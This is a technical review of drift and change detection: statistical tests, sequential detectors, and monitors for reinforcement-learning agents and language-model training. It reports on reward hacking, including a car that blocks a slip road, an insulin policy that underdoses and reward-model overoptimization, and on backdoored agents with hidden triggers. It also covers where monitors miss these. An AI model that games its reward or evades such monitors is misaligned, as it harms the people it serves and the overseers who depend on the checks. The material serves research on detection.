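As with PSI, enough data makes even a trivial shift significant in any of these tests. Suppose the lender's approvals fall from 70.0% to 69.9% and its declines rise from 10.0% to 10.1%. With a million decisions, χ² is 11.4 and the p-value is 0.3%, which is more significant than the ten-point fall in approvals among 200 decisions. In the KS test, with a million values in each batch, a D of 0.002 is significant at the 5% level.

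One response is to ignore the p-value and set a limit on the distance itself. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (Weiß, Hosahalli Prakash and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that monitors the computing load of an automated parking service, counting a feature as shifted when D exceeds 0.15, whatever the batch size. This works for large batches, but in small ones chance alone can push D past the limit. With fewer than about 160 values in each batch, an unchanged feature would cross 0.15 more than 5% of the time.

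Amazon's monitoring service combines the two ideas because some of its customers' models handle heavy traffic and others very little. According to Nigenda and colleagues, the service calculates how likely the data would be if it came from a distribution within a tolerance ε of the baseline, rather than testing whether the distance from the baseline is zero. It has one version of the test for averages and another for the largest change in any one category's share.

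If the lender's approvals have a tolerance of two percentage points, any true share of 68% or more is acceptable. An observed share of 60% is 1.2 standard errors below 68% in a sample of 50 decisions, which could easily be chance. In a sample of 200, it is 2.4 standard errors below, which justifies an alarm. A share of 69.9% never triggers an alarm, even with a million decisions. Nigenda and colleagues wanted a tolerance that non-experts could set, and a change in an average or a share is easier to judge than a number of nats. But a tolerance on shares depends on how the analyst defines the categories. If the analyst splits a number into a hundred narrow bins, a large shift may not change any single bin by two points.

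### The cost of testing every hour

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to each test a monitor runs, so false alarms add up. One test an hour, the schedule of Amazon's service, gives an average of 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false alarms a day and a 71% chance of at least one. Testing 20 features separately each hour gives an average of 24 false alarms a day.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes detection harder. To limit false alarms to one every 30 days, the lender has to test at 1/720, or 0.14%. Its shift then becomes statistically significant at about 254 decisions an hour instead of 116. Pooling all the data since launch and retesting it every hour does not avoid the problem, because an ordinary 5% test applied repeatedly to a growing sample will eventually give a false alarm even if nothing changes. Oda examines borderline cases, where a change is about as large as the threshold for acting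 on it. Repeated testing reached a firm conclusion in 63% of runs, but those conclusions were split almost evenly between the two possible actions.

For continuous monitoring, statisticians therefore replace the 5% level with two measures. The average run length is the expected time until an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the expected time from a real change to the alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens both.

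Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, give a classic formula for the best possible trade-off. If false alarms are to be at least γ observations apart on average, and γ is large, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

log γ / KL(new‖old).

The lender's shift has a KL divergence of 0.024 nats, so with one false alarm per 10,000 decisions, the detection delay is about 380 decisions. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 95 decisions to the delay. Small shifts take far longer to detect because the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the shift. If approvals fell by one point instead of ten, and referrals and declines each rose by half a point, the divergence would be about 0.00026 nats and the delay about 36,000 decisions, some 94 times as long.

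### Adding up evidence

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, achieves this trade-off when the engineer knows both the old distribution and the new one. Each observation x adds the logarithm of its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old, and the total can't fall below zero:

T_new = max(0, T_old + log(p(x)/q(x))).

An alarm goes off when T exceeds a threshold b. For the lender, an approval changes T by −0.154, a referral by +0.223 and a decline by +0.405. A decline followed by a referral takes T from zero to 0.63, and five approvals in a row then return it to zero. The average step is slightly negative before the change, so T stays low, and +0.024 after it, so T climbs. Without the floor at zero, T would fall far below zero during a long normal period and have to climb back before it could reach the threshold. With b = log 10,000, or 9.2, false alarms are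 at least 10,000 decisions apart on average.

CUSUM needs little memory because it stores only the current total. However, it has to be designed for a particular change, and nobody knows in advance how a model will go wrong. Wang and Xie describe two common remedies: running several CUSUMs in parallel, each designed for a different change, and estimating the new distribution as data arrives.

The Page–Hinkley test avoids the need for a second distribution by tracking an average. If μ is the normal average and δ a small allowance, each new value x updates the total by

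g_new = max(0, g_old + x − μ − δ),

and an alarm goes off when g exceeds a limit. Suppose the lender normally declines 10% of applications, sets δ to one percentage point and sets the limit at 20 points. If hourly declines rise to 15%, each hour adds four points and the alarm goes off in the sixth hour. A rise of half a point would probably never set it off. Many versions replace μ with the average of all the data so far, which is convenient but lets a slow change raise the baseline. This version detects increases, and detecting decreases takes a second total with the signs reversed.

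ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, chooses its own baseline. It keeps a window of recent values and tries many ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of two parts differ by more than chance allows, it reports a change and discards the older part. While nothing changes, the window grows and smaller differences become detectable. In the original version, for values between 0 and 1, the gap must exceed

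√(log(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ (a different quantity from the allowance above) sets the false-alarm probability. With δ = 0.002, two parts of 500 decisions must differ by 17 percentage points, and two parts of 5,000 by 6. Common software uses a less demanding formula that accounts for the data's variance.

### Tests that allow constant checking

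Newer methods let an engineer look at the results after every observation without losing control of false alarms. They work like a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the lender's model has changed. Each approval multiplies the money by 0.60/0.70, each referral by 0.25/0.20 and each decline by 0.15/0.10. If the old shares still hold, the average multiplier is

0.70 × 0.857 + 0.20 × 1.25 + 0.10 × 1.5 = 1,

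so the gambler can't expect to make money, whatever the rule for when to stop. A running total with this property, that its expected value never exceeds the starting stake at any stopping time, is an e-process. The probability that it ever reaches c dollars is at most 1/c if nothing has changed. An alarm at $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, however often anyone checks. If the new shares hold from the start, the money typically reaches $100 after about 190 decisions.

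Conformal test martingales extend the idea to unknown distributions. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) scores how unusual each new case is, for example by the size of the model's error, and ranks the score among earlier ones. The share of scores at least as high is the case's conformal p-value, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gambler can bet on low p-values with a wager that multiplies the money by 1.5 − p each time. A p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6 and a p-value of 0.05 by 1.45, so 13 p-values of 0.05 in a row turn $1 into more than $100.

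WATCH adds a way to ignore harmless input drift. A second martingale monitors only the inputs. When it detects a shift, the system starts reweighting the earlier cases to resemble the new ones, and the main martingale raises an alarm only if the errors are still unusual after this adjustment. If the main martingale raises an alarm when the second has detected no shift, the likely cause is concept drift.

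On medical-spending data with a simulated concept drift, WATCH took about 116 observations to detect the change, while an earlier sequential test of the error rate took 537. Both had a 1% limit on ever giving a false alarm. The main monitor needs labels to calculate errors, so late labels delay detection. The false-alarm guarantee also assumes that the weights are correct, but the system has to estimate them. When Oda re-implemented WATCH, it detected abrupt rule changes within 34 to 51 observations, but two of five streams with no change set off false alarms at every threshold tried. The test was small and Oda has a competing method, but it shows that poor weights can cause false alarms. Prinster and colleagues have also corrected the theory behind WATCH, which at first omitted a necessary assumption about how observations depend on the past. The correction does not affect their experiments.

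A guarantee against ever giving a false alarm becomes costly when a monitor runs for a long time. After 1,000 normal decisions, the lender's gambler typically has about a ten-billionth of a dollar left, and once the model changes it takes about 940 decisions just to get back to $1. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new gambler with $1 at every step and adding up everyone's money. If L is the latest multiplier, the total M follows

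M_new = L × (M_old + 1).

As long as nothing changes, the expected value of the total M at any stopping time is no more than the expected number of steps. If the alarm goes off when M reaches 10,000, the average time to a false alarm is therefore at least 10,000 steps. The review *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes e-detectors as the first methods with a provable limit of this kind for many problems where the data's distribution is unknown.

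Shin and colleagues illustrate this with basketball. They monitored the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning or losing margin in each game, looking for a rise in the average from −1 or lower to above +1. They assumed only that the margin never exceeded 80 points, and set the threshold so that false alarms would be at least 1,000 games apart on average. The alarm went off during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

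### Setting a threshold from clean runs

Many useful scores, such as the largest divergence between two versions of a robot's policy during a task, have no known distribution. An engineer can still set a threshold by recording the score in clean runs, where everything worked. The conformal method does this using the same ranking as the p-values above. It sorts the scores from n clean runs from lowest to highest and, for a target false-alarm rate α, sets the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 runs and a 5% target, this is the 95th score. If the next run is also clean and comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time.

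The guarantee covers a whole run if the run's score is the maximum reached during it, however many times the monitor checks. It also holds when observations within a run depend on one another. A 5% limit requires at least 19 clean runs and a 1% limit at least 99, because with fewer runs the required position in the ranked scores is beyond the highest score.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of clean runs the engineer might have collected. The actual rate for a particular threshold will usually be between about 2% and 10% with 99 runs, and between about 4% and 6% with 999. If the clean runs all took place in summer, the guarantee does not apply in winter. It also covers only false alarms, so a monitor can meet it without being able to detect any real change.

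### When observations depend on one another

The standard batch tests assume independent observations, but a policy that acts repeatedly rarely produces them. A car that makes ten decisions a second produces 116 of them in under 12 seconds, nearly all about the same stretch of road. If each reading has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one, and the correlation fades steadily as readings get further apart in time, 1,000 readings estimate the average only as precisely as 53 independent ones would. A test that treats all 1,000 as independent will give far too many false alarms.

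*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) studies this problem for policies that work in episodes, such as single journeys or games. In HalfCheetah, a simulation of a two-legged robot running as fast as it can, rewards stayed correlated for hundreds of steps, and their variance kept changing during the episode. Comparing average rewards, the usual approach, gives noisy steps as much weight as steady ones.

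Their test uses a weighted average instead. They estimate the covariance matrix Σ of the rewards from recorded episodes, which captures how much each step varies and how the steps vary together. Each step's weight is the sum of its row in the inverse matrix, Σ⁻¹. Suppose an episode has two independent steps with variances of 1 and 100. The weights are 1 and 0.01, so the noisy step barely counts. If both rewards fall by one point, the simple average falls by 0.2 of its standard deviation and the weighted average by 1.0, so the weighted test needs about 1/25 as many episodes to detect the drop. Greenberg and Mannor prove that this is the best possible test if the rewards are normally distributed and fall equally at every step. Without the assumption of normality, it is still at least as good as the simple average over many episodes.

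To set the threshold, they string together whole recorded episodes drawn at random, which preserves the dependence within each episode. They run every planned check on this artificial sequence and record the lowest p-value. After many repetitions, they choose the threshold that only 5% of the sequences cross. In HalfCheetah, this kept the chance of a false alarm close to 5% over 50 episodes with 40 checks in each. The main assumptions Greenberg lists are that the episodes are independent of one another and that the recorded ones are a valid reference.

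The researchers' tests did much better than standard ones. When the researchers increased the penalty for movement, their tests detected every case in all three simulated tasks, usually within a few episodes. In a task where the policy balances a pendulum, a test of the average reward missed even a tripled penalty. Some standard tests also did worse with ten full episodes than with the first 100 steps of one, because the later steps were noisier and hid the signal.

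The weights can also make the test less reliable. When the researchers lengthened the pendulum, most rewards fell but the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and the basic weighted test failed. With a shorter pendulum, the tests raised alarms even when the average reward rose. These alarms were correct because the environment had changed, but they did not mean that performance was worse. Running a variant of the weighted test alongside two standard tests was the most reliable option. These tests require a reward at each step, but the method works for any signal recorded in episodes, so an engineer could apply it to a policy's divergence from its baseline.

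### Which tests detect which shifts?

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an early comparison of batch tests on two collections of small images. They added noise, rotated images, removed examples of one class and made other changes, then counted how often each method detected a shift at the 5% level.

| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
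| KS tests on the model's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Chi-square test on the predicted classes | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier two-sample test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The first two rows matter most for monitoring actions. With 100 images, testing a model's probabilities detected about twice as many shifts as counting the same model's final choices. A model can become much less certain of an answer without changing it. With 10,000 images, the KS tests detected every large rotation or zoom but only 10% of cases with slight noise. They also detected a significant difference between the original training and test images of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. This difference did not harm the model, even though the p-value was below one in a billion.

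More recent benchmarks focus on sequential detectors, most of which monitor a model's errors. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, inserted artificial changes into seven real datasets and compared 14 detectors. SEED and STEPD, which compare recent errors with earlier ones, were the most consistent. Page–Hinkley was among the worst, even after tuning. Nearly every detector did worse on gradual changes than on abrupt ones. A detector that monitored only the inputs ranked first when the researchers abruptly scrambled the features but close to last when they swapped labels, which leaves the inputs unchanged.

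Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, rated Page–Hinkley more favorably. In their comparison of ten detectors on 16 datasets, Page–Hinkley was slow but gave few false alarms, while ADWIN detected the most changes and was among the fastest but gave more false alarms. The two benchmarks differ in their data, their scoring and whether they tuned the detectors, so their rankings are weak evidence of which detector will work best in a new application.

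A detector's false alarm rate also depends on the model it monitors. Iovine and colleagues ran DDM, a detector that looks for a rising error rate, on one artificial data stream with different models. Its false alarms were about 238,000 observations apart with one model and 1,400 apart with another. An engineer who chooses a detector from a benchmark still has to measure its false alarms on clean data from the model it will monitor.

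Both benchmarks supply the correct label right after each prediction. Oda also tested a detector with delayed labels. The detector, which compares both the inputs and their relation to the labels, took 1,300 observations to detect concept drift with immediate labels, 2,300 when labels arrived 1,000 observations late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 late. Late labels did not delay its detection of input drift, which needs no labels.

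## Can shifting actions reveal a faulty agent?

A statistical test can show that an agent's actions have changed, but not whether they have changed for the worse. Researchers study this problem mostly in simulations, where they can measure the true reward and check whether the agents with the most unusual actions also perform badly.

### Comparing an agent with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues built an early benchmark of this kind, Polynomaly, while studying reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on the reward its designers specified but fails to do what they wanted. In one simulation, the agent drives a car that has to join a motorway. The designers want short journeys for everyone, but they reward high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop on the slip road so that the many cars on the motorway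 never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the passengers in the stopped car made no progress. In four of the study's nine cases, the true reward fell abruptly once the network reached a certain size, so the drop was hard to predict from the trend among smaller networks.

Their detectors need a trusted policy, one that people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. For this, Pan and colleagues used a small or medium-sized network. They ran the unknown policy in several complete simulations, 5 for traffic and 32 for a COVID task in which the agent sets the level of restrictions. At regular steps, they calculated both policies' action distributions in the state the unknown policy had reached. The Jensen–Shannon divergence or Hellinger distance between the two distributions gives one number for each of these steps. The unknown policy's anomaly score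 is either the mean of these numbers or their range, the largest minus the smallest.

The benchmark has five tasks with 10 to 23 policies each. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic according to its true reward and left out the ambiguous ones. The results below are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 50% is chance.

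| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging: goals wrongly weighted | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging: speed measured only near the junction | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging: speed replaces journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck: goals wrongly weighted | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
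| COVID: political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence tied for best on the bottleneck task but was no better than chance on the COVID task, where the range of Hellinger distances did very well. Both means were also close to chance on the task in which the car learns to stop on the slip road.

The mean is sensitive to lasting differences, and the range to differences concentrated in a few steps. If two policies differ by the same amount at every step, the range is zero. In the COVID task, the reward-hacking agent tightens restrictions earlier than a smaller network does. On most other days both policies may leave the restrictions unchanged, which would explain why the range worked better.

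That explanation is only available after the fact, but an engineer has to choose a statistic before knowing how the agent will go wrong. Averaged over the five tasks, the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence scored 68% and the range 73%, while choosing the best of the three statistics for each task in hindsight would have given 81%. To make that choice beforehand, the engineer would need examples of bad policies with known true rewards, which are rarely available where a monitor is most needed. Raising an alarm when either statistic is high would cover both patterns, but with more false alarms. Weiß and colleagues' system for connected vehicles instead raises a drift alarm only when three different tests of the inputs agree. This reduces false alarms, but the system misses any shift that at least one of the tests fails to detect.

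The samples are also small. The 88.9% on the bottleneck task means that the detector correctly ordered 24 of the 27 pairs formed from nine problematic policies and three acceptable ones. Based on the published scores, a threshold low enough to catch all nine problematic policies would also flag two of the three acceptable ones. Because the benchmark scores finished policies, it tests whether action distances can separate good agents from bad ones, but not whether an alarm would come before the true reward falls.

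A simpler method pools all of an agent's actions and ignores the states in which it took them. *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (2026) does this for robots that learn from human demonstrations. It sorts the robot's and the human's actions into bins and calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. A version of the robot's policy that attends to only a few of its memories had a divergence of 0.06 and succeeded more often than a standard version with a divergence of 0.07. The difference in divergence is small, so this is weak evidence for the measure.

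### When small differences matter

Large differences in action can be harmless, as when one car overtakes a little earlier than another. Small ones can be disastrous. Suppose a new policy has a 1% chance at each step of an irreversible action, such as driving off the road, which the trusted policy never takes. Over the 270 steps of one of Pan and colleagues' traffic simulations, the chance of at least one such action is

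1 − 0.99^270 ≈ 93%.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.0035 nats at every step, so its range is zero. The divergence for the lender's shift in the earlier example was larger, at 0.0058 nats.

Small differences between policies can also add up to harm when no single action is dangerous. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes an agent that controls insulin for a simulated patient with diabetes. The flawed reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the agent learns to give slightly less than a trusted policy would. Its action distribution stays close to the trusted policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

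They therefore propose comparing occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × E[Σ γᵗ × 1(state s and action a at step t)].

The indicator 1(…) equals 1 when the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight, and multiplying by 1 − γ makes the values sum to 1. In the insulin example, the occupancy measure includes the glucose levels, so it shows the harm directly.

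Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a link between this measure and the true reward. Let r be the correlation between the flawed reward and the true one, measured on the states and actions of the trusted policy. If both gains are in standard deviations of the respective reward under the trusted policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in flawed reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Here χ² is a divergence between the occupancy measures of the new and trusted policies, equal to the average of μ_new/μ_trusted − 1 over the new policy's experience. It grows quickly when the new policy spends time in situations the trusted one rarely met. Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy spends 10% of its time in situations that took up 1% of the trusted policy's time, with the rest of its time split in the same proportions as before. Then χ² is 0.82, and the formula guarantees an improvement in true reward only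 if the flawed reward has risen by more than 0.54 standard deviations. χ² is infinite, and the guarantee fails, if the new policy does anything the trusted policy never did. Laidlaw and colleagues show that almost no penalty on action distributions can provide a similar guarantee in general.

Occupancy measures are harder to calculate than action distributions because a policy's network outputs its action probabilities but not how often it will reach each state. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a second network to tell the two policies' experiences apart, much as in a classifier two-sample test.

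Their experiments train agents on flawed rewards and penalize divergence from a trusted policy. In the insulin task, the true reward (in thousands) was −72.6 for the trusted policy and −599 for an agent trained without a penalty. The best agent with a penalty on action divergence reached −73.4, slightly worse than the trusted policy. The best with a penalty on occupancy divergence reached −47.6, close to the −43.4 of an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task, occupancy penalties also improved on the trusted policy, while action penalties brought almost no improvement. The two penalties gave much closer results in the traffic task, with −1.15 for occupancy and −1.29 for actions, compared with −2.28 for the trusted policy.

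This is good evidence that action distances can miss harmful behaviour, but only indirect support for using occupancy in a monitor. The researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, and an operator often can't measure the true reward. A high occupancy divergence also doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because a better policy reaches different states too, as the improved insulin policy must have done. A change in the environment can also raise the divergence, unless the engineer runs both policies in the same realistic simulator.

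### Agents with hidden triggers

Action monitoring can be more useful when an attacker has tampered with an agent. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the agent to behave normally until it encounters a trigger, and then to act harmfully. The trigger might be a small patch in the corner of the screen. Many defences look for unusual rewards, but newer attacks keep the rewards looking normal.

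Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, look at the action probabilities instead. From clean runs, they record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the probability the agent gives to each action. At each later step, the drift score is

½ Σ ((p − μ)/σ)², summed over the actions.

If the agent normally gives braking a probability of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02, a probability of 0.11 adds 4.5 to the score. The method judges a whole run by combining the average score with the share of steps whose scores would be rare in clean runs. It sets the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of results from clean runs. During a run, after five high scores in a row, a separate safeguard replaces about half of the agent's actions with typical ones from clean runs.

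In four Atari games, AUROC was above 90%. In Breakout, a clean agent scored about 445 points, a triggered agent 33, and a triggered agent with the safeguard 518. Against attacks designed to keep rewards looking normal, the safeguard restored all the performance the agents had lost, while the better of two rival methods restored 72%.

Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoor distorts the action distribution even before anyone activates it, which would make early warning possible. However, they describe the AUROC test as measuring recognition of activated triggers, so it doesn't show how well the score works before an attack. The direction of the distortion also varies. In Breakout, tampered agents had more extreme drift scores than clean ones. In a simulated sumo match between two agents, clean behaviour varied widely as the opponents reacted to each other, and the tampered agent's scores were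 unusually uniform. An alarm set off only by high scores would miss this, and they adapt their method for games with several agents. They haven't yet tested it against attackers who deliberately keep drift low, and they note that new opponents or an updated policy may require a new baseline.

### Changed environments and faulty sensors

Most deployed agents face wear and changing conditions rather than sabotage. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine faults in LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. The policy was fixed and landed well under normal conditions. Each fault began at step 166 of a 500-step run, with 20 runs per fault.

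The detectors mainly use states and how they change, not the policy's action probabilities. For five of the faults, including noisy sensors, the researchers altered the recorded observations after the run. The agent never saw the altered data, so these tests can't show how a faulty sensor changes an agent's actions. The detectors identified most of these faults easily, with a best AUROC above 99% for four of the five.

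The other faults affected the spacecraft during the run and were harder to detect. For each one, the table compares the detector with the highest AUROC and the one that raised an alarm soonest. Delays are in steps, and 334 means the alarm never went off.

| Fault | Highest AUROC | Its delay | Shortest delay | Its AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine command gets stuck | 91.9% | 45 | 32 | 88.9% |
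| All movements become larger | 92.7% | 297 | 27 | 89.9% |
| Movements grow gradually larger | 86.9% | 326 | 81 | 79.9% |
| Movements larger only when the main engine fires | 63.6% | 334 | 146 | 47.0% |

For the last three faults, the detector with the highest AUROC was a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It was slow to raise an alarm because its threshold was the highest score in a set of normal data. A detector that uses statistics of recent readings, such as their average and variability, was much faster for two of these faults and nearly as accurate for one of them. A short delay alone doesn't show that a detector works. The fastest detector for the main-engine fault had an AUROC below 50%, so its alarms were probably unrelated to the fault.

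The benchmark also shows that a common way of evaluating detectors, comparing steps before and after a fault, can overstate their accuracy. Mittag and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 90% this way for a detector that tracks how quickly similar trajectories move apart. But the detector's scores also rose towards the end of normal runs. When they compared faulty and normal runs at the same time step, its AUROC dropped to 54%. Tests of action monitors need the same control, because a healthy agent also acts differently at the start and end of a task.

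*A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses the agent's network to detect unfamiliar states. For each action, the method records the network's internal features in the states where the agent chooses that action, and these features form a cluster. A new state counts as abnormal if its features are far from every cluster. This can reveal a corrupted image even if the agent still chooses its usual action.

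Another approach measures how closely actions depend on states. Mutual information is the number of bits that the state reveals about the action. It is 0 if the agent ignores the state and 2 if the state fully determines which of four equally common actions the agent takes. Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025), in *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, found that mutual information rose from 0.84 to 2.83 bits as a simulated robot arm learned to reach for targets. They then froze the policy and added noise to either the arm's sensors or its movements.

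The mutual information between state and action hardly changed, falling by 0.058 bits with noisy sensors and rising by 0.003 bits with noisy movements. The information that actions give about the next state fell more, by 0.668 bits with noisy sensors and 0.177 bits with noisy movements. The size of this drop could therefore help an engineer tell a bad sensor from a bad motor. However, these figures come from a single training run, and a severe motor fault might look like a mild sensor fault.

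Reid and colleagues suggest that such measures can reveal trouble before performance visibly declines, but they don't compare when the measures shift with when performance drops. Their setup makes a long lead time unlikely. They calculate each value from 2,000 steps, and the trained arm needs only about four steps to reach a target, so each value covers roughly 500 attempts. An operator who could see whether the arm was reaching its targets would probably notice a serious fault much sooner.

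### Combining actions with other signals

In *Uncertainty-Aware Zero-Touch Drift Management for Trustworthy DRL in 5G/6G Networks*, Ameur, Brik and Ksentini monitor an agent that divides a simulated mobile network's capacity among three types of service. Their drift index gives equal weight to changes in service quality, the Jensen–Shannon distance between current and past state–action distributions, and the agent's uncertainty about its decisions. It detected drift with 91% accuracy, compared with 70% for a method that monitors only rewards. The reward monitor caught nearly as much drift as the index (87% versus 93%), but 43% of its alarms were false, compared with 11% of the index's.

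These results don't show how much the actions contributed. Ameur and colleagues point out that the state–action part has the highest correlation with the index, at 0.81. But that part makes up a third of the index, and given how the three parts correlate with one another, its correlation with the index would be about 0.82 if all three varied equally. The state–action distribution also changes when only the traffic changes. The system updates its baseline whenever there is no alarm, so it could miss a slow decline. The main test used a sudden, lasting change instead.

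Detecting change is even harder while agents are learning. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) trained two agents to cooperate. One sees the colour of the target and sends a message, and the other uses the message to find it. After 20,000 episodes, the researchers either changed the colours or rewarded the agents for going to a different target. Their method monitors rewards rather than actions. It smooths the rewards, measures how sharply the smoothed values fluctuate, and applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the result.

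It detected the changes after about 250 to 260 episodes on average, with roughly 10 false alarms in the 20,000 episodes beforehand. A simpler version, which tests the smoothed rewards directly, took only 52 episodes to flag the colour change. That is about what one would expect by chance, because it had already given about 300 false alarms, or one every 67 episodes. Testing the raw rewards missed the change in two of three runs for each scenario. The colour change barely affected average rewards, even though the agents' old messages might no longer work. Comparing what each agent does in the same situation before and after the change might reveal more, but the agents' actions also change as they learn.

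### Which moves first, actions or rewards?

Monitoring actions can reveal a fault earlier than monitoring reward when the reward is delayed or flawed. If an updated insulin policy starts giving smaller doses, comparing it with the old policy can show the change at the first dose, before the patient's glucose drifts and long before any lasting harm. With reward hacking, the observed reward may keep rising, so the operator can detect the problem only from the actions or their consequences.

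Rewards can shift before actions do when the environment changes in a way that the agent can't observe. If a car's brakes wear out, a fixed policy initially brakes as before, and the first sign is a longer stopping distance. The agent brakes harder only once it gets too close to the car ahead. In Saberi Khomami and Vassileva's experiment, the new target affected rewards immediately, but the agents could change their behaviour only by learning from those rewards.

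A healthy agent may also act differently because it is adapting, even if its policy is fixed, as with the car that braked more often in a busier district. Lee and Shim (2025) note in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* that when the environment is fully predictable and a fixed policy always takes the same action in the same state, new states or actions mean the environment has changed. For less predictable environments, they compare sequences of states by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into another. A large count suggests that the environment has changed, but not that the agent is coping badly.

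If the agent is still learning, its policy should move away from the old one when conditions change, so divergence alone is a poor reason for an alarm. Running the old and new policies under the new conditions and comparing their true rewards is more informative. If the true reward is unavailable, someone has to judge whether the new actions make sense.

A change in a policy's actions can give early warning of a fault even when the policy adapts to it successfully. Suppose one of a drone's motors is weakening and the policy compensates by sending it more power. The drone flies as well as before and its reward stays the same, but the commands to that motor keep rising until they reach their limit. A monitor that compares those commands with the ones from the drone's first flights could reveal the wear in time to replace the motor.

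## Can divergence warn of failed language-model training?

In each step of reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to each prompt in a batch, a reward function scores the answers, and an update makes the tokens of the better ones more likely. The scores come from a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, or from a program that checks answers, for example to maths problems. Sometimes a training run collapses, meaning that reward and accuracy fall sharply and may never recover. Engineers want warning before a collapse because a run can occupy dozens of processors for days.

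People who train language models track two divergences. The first is between the model in training and a frozen copy of the model it started from, called the reference model, and it normally grows as the model learns. The second is between two programs that run the same weights, one to generate the answers and one to compute the updates, and it should be zero.

### Distance from the reference model

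The KL divergence from the reference model entered language-model training as a penalty. In the standard set-up, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy‖reference),

where β sets the price of moving away. A reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy close to more familiar text.

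The classic evidence that this distance matters comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised language models against a small one, its scores kept rising, but the large one's scores rose, levelled off and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in the large model's score under reinforcement learning roughly followed

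R(d) = d × (a − b × log d),

where a and b depend on the small reward model. With a = 1 and b = 1/3, for example, the gain peaks at a KL of about 55 nats. By 200 nats a third of it has gone, and by about 400 nats all of it.

Training would ideally stop at the curve's peak, but finding the peak requires the true reward, which the operator doesn't have. The peak's position also depends on the size of the reward model and the amount of data used to train it. Gao and his co-authors found that picking the best of many sampled answers used far less KL than reinforcement learning did, so the same KL can correspond to very different amounts of optimisation. In their set-up, adding a KL penalty worked no better than stopping earlier.

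Current practice on the penalty varies. Zhang used a small one, with β = 0.001. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) followed other recent work on mathematical reasoning and left it out. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) suggests a β of at least 0.001 and treats a KL above about 0.5 as a sign that the policy has moved too far. This handbook is based on the author's own runs on one or a few processors. It does not specify whether the 0.5 is per token or per answer, which makes the threshold hard to apply.

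Some failures show up in this divergence. In what Verma calls reference drift, the KL climbs without limit and the reward keeps rising while accuracy on held-out questions falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. In another failure, the model learns to collect reward with repetitive nonsense, and the KL rises over steps 50 to 150. But the KL also rises in successful training, so distinguishing failure from success requires a held-out test.

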